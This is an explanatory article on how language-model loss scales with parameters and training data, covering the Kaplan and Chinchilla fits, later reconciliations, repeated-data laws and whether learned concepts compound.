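# How language model ability grows with parameters and data, and whether learned concepts compound

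## What is being measured, and what would it mean for concepts to compound?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The predictions improve when developers make the networks larger and train them on more text, regularly enough that researchers can plot a smooth curve and extend it to models nobody has built yet. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. They show diminishing returns, since each further improvement takes a much larger model or much more text.

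There is an argument that ability should nevertheless grow faster than such curves suggest. A model that has the concepts of a sonnet and a tax return can perhaps write a sonnet about a tax return, even if its training text contained no such poem. There are far more pairs of concepts than concepts, and still more sets of four, so learning modestly more might enormously increase what a model can do. On this view, concepts compound. That phrase covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another. To tell them apart, we first need to know what researchers measure.

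### Parameters, tokens and compute

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count, N, is the model's size. Training tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from, and their count, D, is the amount of data. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) reports that the model M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 200,064 different tokens, and that it was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. M2 is a "mixture of experts", which means that each layer sends a token through only a few of its sub-networks (8 of 256 in M2), so each token uses only 9.8 billion of the parameters. The size of such a model can therefore mean either its total parameter count or the number of parameters each token uses.

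Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about six operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND operations. That is about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For M2, counting only the parameters used for each token, it is about 1.7 × 10²⁴, or roughly three times as much.

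### Loss

During training, the network takes the text so far as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The training program then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

The loss measures how bad the predictions were. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The calculation below uses made-up probabilities.

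| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average of the last column, 2.70, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 15, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would lower the loss to 2.47. In practice, researchers average over many tokens of text that they kept out of training.

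Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can get better at tasks without its loss changing. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the example of letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which drastically raises its ability but doesn't change its log-perplexity.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

No model will ever give "chocolate" a probability of 1 in that sentence, because people also really like jazz. The best conceivable predictor would give each word exactly the frequency with which people write it at that point, and it would still be surprised some of the time. The loss that remains for such a predictor is the entropy floor. Whatever a real model has above the floor is its excess loss. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, write the split out. If *p(w)* is the true probability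 of a word and *q(w)* the model's, then

$$\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{1}{q(w)} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{1}{p(w)}}_{\text{entropy floor}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{excess loss}}$$

The excess term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

Two cases with the same loss show why the split matters. A model predicting coin tosses gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, at every toss, and all of it is floor. Arora and Goyal borrow the second case from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." When asked who feared violence, a model that has not learned to resolve pronouns will split evenly between councilmen and demonstrators. Its loss is again 0.69, but all of it is excess, because a human reader is certain of the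 answer. Arora and Goyal point out that the two kinds of loss can't be separated using only the text and the model's score. One also has to know how predictable the text is to people.

The floor varies with the kind of text and how the tokenizer splits it. It also falls as the predictor sees more of the preceding text, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69 by fitting their own data. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4, which is well below that estimate but doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI measured the loss on its internal program code. OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor for that code.

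Not knowing the floor makes it hard to tell from the curve how much progress a model has made. If its loss drops from 2.0 to 1.9, it has removed a tenth of the loss above the floor when the floor is 1.0, but half when the floor is 1.8.

### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^(−b). On a plot with two logarithmic axes it is a straight line, and the exponent *b* is its steepness. Its characteristic property is that multiplying *x* by some factor always multiplies *y* by the same factor, wherever one starts. In the data of Kaplan and colleagues the exponent for model size was about 0.076, so that each doubling of N multiplied the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss at that rate takes 13 doublings, or a model about 9,000 times larger. (A pure power law would eventually carry the loss to zero, which the floor forbids. Later fits, which the next section takes up, apply the power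 law to the excess and add the floor as a constant.)

With compound interest, money grows by a fixed percentage each year. The loss shrinks by a fixed percentage each time the number of parameters doubles, so each reduction requires adding twice as many parameters as the one before. If something in language models does compound, the loss curve alone doesn't show it.

### Features

Claims about a network's concepts require something inside the network that corresponds to a concept. At each layer, the network turns a token into a list of numbers called activations, which has 3,072 entries in M2. We can treat this list as the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a concept, and it is usually a direction in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction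 for furriness, where inputs that lie further along the direction describe furrier things. When several features are active at once, the network adds their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength.

There is good evidence for many such directions. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model wrote more about the bridge. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also lists exceptions. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The result can also depend on how the researcher describes the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a simple linear test could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but it could tell "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 percent accuracy.

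There is no agreed list of a model's concepts to count. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions of a feature and committed to none. They did want to exclude mixtures, so that "cat" and "car" would each count as a feature but "cat plus car" would not. Anyone who counts combinations of concepts relies on a rule like this, because otherwise the combinations would already be on the list of concepts.

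A network can also hold more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to pack five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were often active together, the network kept two, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable as long as neighbours are rarely active together. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks. *How Many Features Can a Language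 Model Store* (2026) examines the limit for a layer of given width, which a later section discusses.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Concepts compound" can mean that the number of possible feature combinations grows faster than the model (the counting claim), or that models become competent at combinations of skills that didn't appear together in training (the combination claim). It can also mean that making each step slightly more reliable lets a model complete much longer tasks (the chaining claim), or that concepts already learned make further ones easier to learn (the acceleration claim).

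The counting claim follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. Two thousand concepts form 1,999,000 pairs and about 665 billion sets of four, so doubling the concepts multiplies the pairs by about 4 and the sets of four by about 16. In general, the number of sets of *k* concepts grows roughly as the *k*-th power of the number of concepts. The claim depends only a little on how quickly concepts accumulate as models grow. Suppose a model needs four times the parameters to hold twice the concepts. Then the number of pairs grows in proportion to the parameter count, and the number of sets of four grows as its square. It would count against the claim if larger models held hardly any more features than small ones, but otherwise the claim holds for large enough sets.

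The number of strings a model can produce is little evidence of its ability, which depends on which outputs it gets right. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^L strings of length L, so M2's vocabulary gives 200,064¹⁰, or about 10⁵³, strings of ten tokens. Softmax never returns zero, so M2 gives every one of them some probability. So does a network with random parameters, and so does a rule that ignores the text and gives each token a probability of 1 in 200,064, at a loss of 12.2. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on a single vocabulary, and the smallest could produce as many strings as the largest. The larger models distribute probability better over the same strings. Similarly, a network can add any few feature directions together and get a point in the space, but the later layers may not do anything sensible with that point.

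That is the subject of the combination claim, and the large counts give it some support because they limit what a model can have memorised. A skill here is an ability that a text calls for, such as resolving a pronoun or adding two numbers, and 10,000 skills form about 416 trillion sets of four. If M2's training text were cut into passages of 100 tokens, the passages would cover only about 5 percent of those sets, even on the generous assumptions that each passage draws on eight skills and no set of four ever recurs. Arora and Goyal use this kind of reasoning to argue that a model competent at even a tenth of such combinations must have acquired some that it never saw.

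Two test designs follow from this. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and Gupta, 2023) draws a random set of skills from a list and asks a model for a short text that shows all of them, on the assumption that the training data is unlikely to contain anything similar. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) uses a more controlled version, fine-tuning a model on texts that combine up to three skills and then testing it on combinations of four and five, and on skills left out of the fine-tuning. The model had already been trained on ordinary web text, so these skills were held out only from the fine-tuning. Success on unseen combinations supports the claim that concepts compound. Judging a failure requires a baseline. A model that applies each of four skills correctly 90 percent of the time, independently, should manage all four about 66 percent of the time. A score well below that points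 to trouble combining skills, and a score that falls as combinations get rarer in the training text suggests recall.

The chaining claim does not strictly need concepts. If a model completes each step of a task with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5 percent, 138 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) builds on this calculation and explicitly assumes that accuracy stays constant and errors are independent. A model whose accuracy per step drops as the task goes on, or whose mistakes make further mistakes more likely, would therefore be evidence against the claim.

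Only the acceleration claim describes compounding in the sense of compound interest, where a larger stock grows faster. Evidence for it would be that, among models of equal size, those that had already learned more concepts needed fewer examples to learn the same new one. If they needed as many or more, that would count against the claim. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with less data than small ones, but this doesn't show whether earlier concepts helped with later ones, because it compares networks of different sizes, each trained from scratch. Nor does the flattening of the loss curve as data grows refute acceleration. The concepts still missing late in training may simply be the rare ones, and examples of a rare concept can take a long time to appear, however quickly the model learns from each.

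## How does loss fall as parameters and data grow?

Loss falls roughly as a power law in both parameters and data, down to a floor. Researchers have kept this general form since 2020 but revised the constants, which changed the advice on how to divide training compute between model size and data. The best fit available in 2020 implied that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Since 2022, the standard advice has been to increase model size and training data in about equal proportion.

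### The 2020 fit

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When data was plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters, and when the model was large enough, it depended on the number of tokens:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

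The two large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. At a fixed parameter count, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, which is why a law with N as its only variable works.

Since larger models need less data to reach a given loss, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off. In their fit, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of data as only C^0.27, so the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

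Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. With compute C divided as they recommended, loss fell as C^−0.050. But the data grew so slowly that a model limited by its data could improve only as about C^−0.03. With enough compute, the first law would therefore predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that the laws would cross at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the model and data sizes could be off by an order of magnitude. They conjectured that models at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. In hindsight, the slow growth of the data seems to have caused the contradiction. If data instead grows as the square root of compute, the data law gives C^−0.048, and the contradiction almost disappears.

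### The 2022 fit

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They followed the training curves of models of fixed sizes and noted which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of several sizes on each, and looked for the bottom of the resulting valley in the loss.
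- They fitted a formula to all the final losses.

The formula is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the entropy floor. The parameter term is the loss above that floor that a network of size N would have even with unlimited training text, and the data term is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. The table below shows the formula's values for Gopher, Chinchilla, and larger versions of Chinchilla.

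| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.201 | 1.891 |
| Ten times the tokens | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.169 | 1.859 |
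| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |

Increasing both parameters and data tenfold takes a hundred times the compute. This lowers the total loss by about 6 percent and halves the excess loss. The table also shows why neither parameters nor data can replace the other. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would still have an excess loss of 0.163.

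Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, so comparing them tests the advice. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of text from many sources. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against 7.75 for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's training data, which was more than four times the size of Gopher's. They also ran a smaller and more direct test with a budget of 10²¹ operations. The best size for that budget was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under theirs. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

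### Dividing a compute budget

The best division follows from the formula and from C ≈ 6ND. Suppose we make a model 1 percent larger and cut its data by 1 percent, so that the compute stays the same. The parameter term shrinks by about α percent of its value, and the data term grows by about β percent of its value. As long as the saving is greater than the cost, we should keep enlarging the model. At the optimum the two are equal:

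$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If α and β are equal, the model and the data should both grow as the square root of compute. If β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly, so the data should grow faster than the model. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, all well below the 0.73 estimated in 2020.

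Substituting the optimal N and D into the formula gives an excess loss that falls as C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is about −0.15 with these constants. Halving the excess loss therefore takes about 90 times the compute, even with the best split between parameters and data.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio people usually remember from Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who also has to pay for running the model will often prefer a smaller one trained for much longer. MiniMax trained M2, the model from the previous section, on 127 tokens per parameter, or about 3,000 counting only the parameters that each token uses.

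### Why the two fits disagreed

An exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 led developers to use a lot of compute inefficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the higher exponent to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Training programs usually lower it gradually over the run, and a model does best if the decline ends when the training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. Those losses were higher than short runs with schedules of matching length would have reached, so training on less data looked worse than it was.

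Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a more mundane cause. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding parameters out of N. These make up the table that turns each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. In a large model the table is a negligible share of the total, but in a small model it can be most of it. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, Pearce and Song estimated the relation as

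$$N_{total} \approx N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

where N on the right excludes the embeddings. A model with 1 million other parameters then has 5.7 million in total. To make the total ten times larger, one has to raise the other parameters to about 40 million, a fortyfold increase. Someone who counts only those will think that the best model size grows much faster with compute than it really does.

To check whether this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song used the formula fitted to the Chinchilla data to generate artificial training curves for models as small as those of 2020, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they left them out.

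*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the 2020 procedure and corrected it one step at a time. Its target was an exponent of 0.88 rather than 0.73, because 0.73 comes from a fit that Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted for batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters.

| Step | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
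| Reproduction of the 2020 procedure | 0.864 |
| Count the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary | 0.699 |
| Correct the warm-up | 0.603 |
| Match the decline of the learning rate to each run | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimiser settings for each model size | 0.518 |

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 procedure, it lasted about 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. A model with 78 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would finish training before the warm-up ended.

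In both reconstructions, the biggest single cause of the gap is how parameters tied to the vocabulary are counted. The explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues gave accounts for little in either. Matching the decline of the learning rate lowered the exponent by only 0.03 in the table above, and raised it from 0.46 to 0.49 in Pearce and Song's small experiments. The two reconstructions differ on how much the remaining training settings matter. In the stepwise one, which used the larger models, those settings account for almost half of the gap, so counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

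### What the refit changed

The 2022 formula had a problem too, because it conflicts with the design of Chinchilla, the model that made it famous. With the rounded constants above, αA/N^α is 0.028 for Chinchilla and βB/D^β is 0.046. The two should be equal at the optimum, so by this formula Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) identifies the reason. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their raw data, only a plot in which the colour of each point showed its loss. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted 240 points from the image file, converted the colours back into numbers, and fitted the same formula again. They got clearly different constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped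 before it had found the best constants. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print. Because D is so large, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

One clue was that the uncertainty range Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the exponent of model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

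| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α (parameters) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β (data) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla: excess loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Chinchilla: total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both: excess loss | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Ten times both: total loss | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

With the refit, both sides of the balance come to 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the model was close to its optimum. All three methods now lead to the same recommendation.

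The refit also changes the estimated floor, which affects the excess far more than the total loss. The two fits differ by less than 2 percent on Chinchilla's total loss, but by more than a third on its excess. In both fits, increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold removes about half of the excess (50 percent in one and 56 percent in the other).

### How fits go wrong

The constants can be badly wrong even if the fitting program works perfectly. If a team trains all its models at 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio widely considered the best, then parameters and data always grow together, and the team can't tell how much each lowered the loss.

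In a made-up example of this problem, both exponents are 0.35, and one team member proposes A = 500 and B = 2,000 while another proposes A = 850 and B = 1,000. At 20 tokens per parameter, the two laws give practically the same loss for every model size, so more runs at that ratio would not settle which is right. For a model with a billion parameters, the excess is 0.85 under both laws at that ratio, but at 200 tokens per parameter it is 0.58 under the first and 0.71 under the second.

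Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that when all runs share the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the closer α and β are, the harder it is to estimate A and B separately. In practice, the exponents are close. Varying the ratio addresses this problem. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters and compared scaling laws fitted to different subsets of them. Subsets in which parameters and tokens varied more independently gave better predictions for held-out models in 97.3 percent of the comparisons. They also checked whether 24 published studies had varied the ratio enough, and only 11 passed, including the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures were mild, so those studies' fits can still be useful, but they provide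 little evidence about the separate roles of parameters and data. The experiments used very small models and a single architecture, but the argument about A and B is algebraic and doesn't depend on model size.

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. Two of the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used give slightly different exponents, 0.50 from training curves and 0.46 from the formula (using the faulty fit), so their estimates of how much text a model should have diverge when extrapolated to larger models.

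| Parameters | Tokens, from training curves | Tokens, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 410 billion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 94 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

The two answers differ by 15 percent at the bottom of the range Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and by a factor of more than six at 10 trillion parameters. They also found that the line they were extending was slightly curved. Straight lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs had different slopes, which suggested that the best models at very large compute budgets might be even smaller.

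The settings of the training program also affect loss, as the step from 0.574 to 0.518 showed. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling laws, traces disagreements about the best ratio of tokens to parameters to differences in the equation, the training setup and the fitting method. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that even the power-law form may be an artefact of fits with too little freedom. It is safest to treat a scaling law as a summary of one family of models on one kind of text, trustworthy for perhaps a few steps beyond the largest run. M2 activates only some of its parameters, so its ratio can be calculated in two ways. Counting all parameters gives 127, which is within the range that Hoffmann and colleagues covered, while counting only the active ones gives 3,000, which is far outside it. Their formula doesn't specify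 which ratio to use for such a model.

### When there is no new text

All of these laws assume that the model sees each piece of text about once. Developers who run short of good text can train the model on it several times. The Chinchilla formula counts a token the same the tenth time as the first, even though the model must learn less from it by then.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed replacing D with a smaller number, the effective data. If a dataset has U different tokens and the model makes R further passes after the first, the effective data is

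$$\hat{D} = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

where R* is a constant to be fitted. Take R* = 10 as an illustration. Four further passes give 4.3 times U, almost as good as fresh text, which would have given 5. Forty further passes give only 10.8 times U, and no number of passes can give more than 11. (The full version treats surplus parameters the same way.)

In this formula repetition becomes pointless but never harmful. In reality a model that rereads the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text goes up. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count every repeated token in full but add a penalty:

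$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\cdot R\cdot\frac{N}{U}$$

They fitted this to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes over the text. The benefit of another pass keeps shrinking while the penalty keeps growing, so eventually another pass does more harm than good. The penalty is also larger for large models on small datasets. A more detailed version with four constants fits better still, and in it each pass does more damage than the one before.

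Lovelace and colleagues then computed the best model under each law, trained all of these models, and compared the results, which few such studies do. They got the following results with 500 million unique tokens.

| Compute (operations) | Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 10¹⁹ | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
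| 10¹⁹ | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute under the Chinchilla law produced a worse model. Only the penalty law led to an improvement, with a much larger model and fewer passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite when data is short, favouring smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the conflict to a choice in that earlier analysis. Their formula also fits the earlier data better, including runs that had been discarded as outliers.

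How soon repetition becomes harmful depends on training settings as well as the text. One such setting, weight decay, pulls all parameters slightly towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. When Lovelace and colleagues used ten times the usual amount, the penalty constant P fell by about 70 percent. In the formula above, that allows about three times as many further passes for the same penalty. They held the other settings constant, but *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that fixed settings lead to poor recommendations at other scales. The exact numbers of passes in the table are therefore unlikely to carry over to much larger models, though the reason for an eventual turning point probably still applies.

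The Chinchilla formula also fails when there is very little training text. For a model trained on a thousand tokens, the data term alone is about 59, but guessing evenly across a 32,000-token vocabulary gives a loss of only 10.4. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) proposes a formula that levels off at the loss of an even guess when data is scarce and becomes the Chinchilla law when data is plentiful. Its extrapolations were the most accurate on every published set of language models he tested. When the cost of data is included, the formula's optimum shifts towards smaller collections of text and more passes over them.

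*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how to lower loss when text is limited but compute is not. One way is to make a single model ever larger, with enough weight decay or similar measures to keep it from overfitting. Another is to train an ensemble of several models on the same text, each with a different random start and data order, and average their scores for the next token. The ensemble can achieve a lower loss than one large model with the same total number of parameters, and the advantage remains in the limit of infinitely many parameters. The data term in a scaling law therefore measures what can be learned from the text with a particular training method, rather than everything that could be learned from it.

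### Better text

The laws above also hold the kind of text fixed, although developers have changed it a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han tried to measure how much these changes contributed to pretraining progress between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the architecture, the optimiser and many smaller settings. The collections start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, and end with scrapes of the whole web filtered by trained classifiers. Patel and Han then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, including old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text.

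They couldn't compare these models by loss, because each collection has its own minimum loss and a model does best on the kind of text it was trained on. Instead, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks and measured how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score with a newer recipe or collection. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, as simply adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the text explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

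The ratio may be quite different for large models. A budget of 10¹⁹ operations is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han themselves give two reasons for caution. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a large model may be able to learn from mediocre text too and benefit from the larger quantity. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which brings back the problem of repeated passes. Many of the improvements to recipes since 2019 are meant to keep very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment with small models shows almost none of this benefit, because small models rarely had those problems.

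## Why does loss follow a power law, and what does that imply about concepts?

Loss could fall by the same amount whether a larger model learns more concepts or represents the same concepts more accurately, so a fitted curve can't show which happened. Several mechanisms would produce a power law, and they imply different things about concepts. In one, the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In another, even a small model represents nearly all the concepts, but they interfere with each other. The measured exponents are not precise enough to determine which mechanism is correct.

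### Learning the common skills first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, called quanta, which include the recall of single facts, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. It also assumes that networks learn the most used skills first, and that the probability of a prediction needing the *k*-th most common skill follows a power law, proportional to k^−(α+1). In the simplest version, each prediction depends on at most one skill, and lacking that skill always raises the loss by the same amount.

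The excess loss of a model with the first *n* skills is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it lacks:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

For a worked example, let α be 0.34, the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found for parameters.

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Removed by the last doubling | Removed per thousand new skills |
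|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | | |
| 2,000 | 6.3% | 1.7 points | 1.67 points |
| 4,000 | 4.9% | 1.3 points | 0.66 points |
| 8,000 | 3.9% | 1.0 points | 0.26 points |
| 16,000 | 3.1% | 0.8 points | 0.10 points |

Each doubling removes 21 percent of the remaining excess loss. The reduction therefore shrinks each time, even though the model learns twice as many new skills as it did in the previous doubling.

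If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). In the example, ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills, but ten times the text contains enough examples for only 5.6 times as many.

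On this account, a model can keep gaining concepts even as its loss curve flattens. A model with a hundred times the parameters, trained on about 480 times the text, would have a hundred times the skills and about 10,000 times the pairs of skills, while its excess loss would still be about a fifth of the smaller model's. The counting claim would easily hold, but the added skills would all be rare, so few predictions would depend on any one of them.

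Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial task they had built to fit it. Each input contains 100 bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and some subtasks are far more common than others. The average loss fell smoothly and roughly as predicted, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this task that is simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, a skill's strength is the product of two parameters, and the size of each parameter sets how fast the other grows. Both start near zero, so a skill stays weak for a long time and then strengthens quickly, and common skills do so earlier than rare ones. The researchers built the skills into the model, so it explains the order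 in which skills are learned but not how a network finds them.

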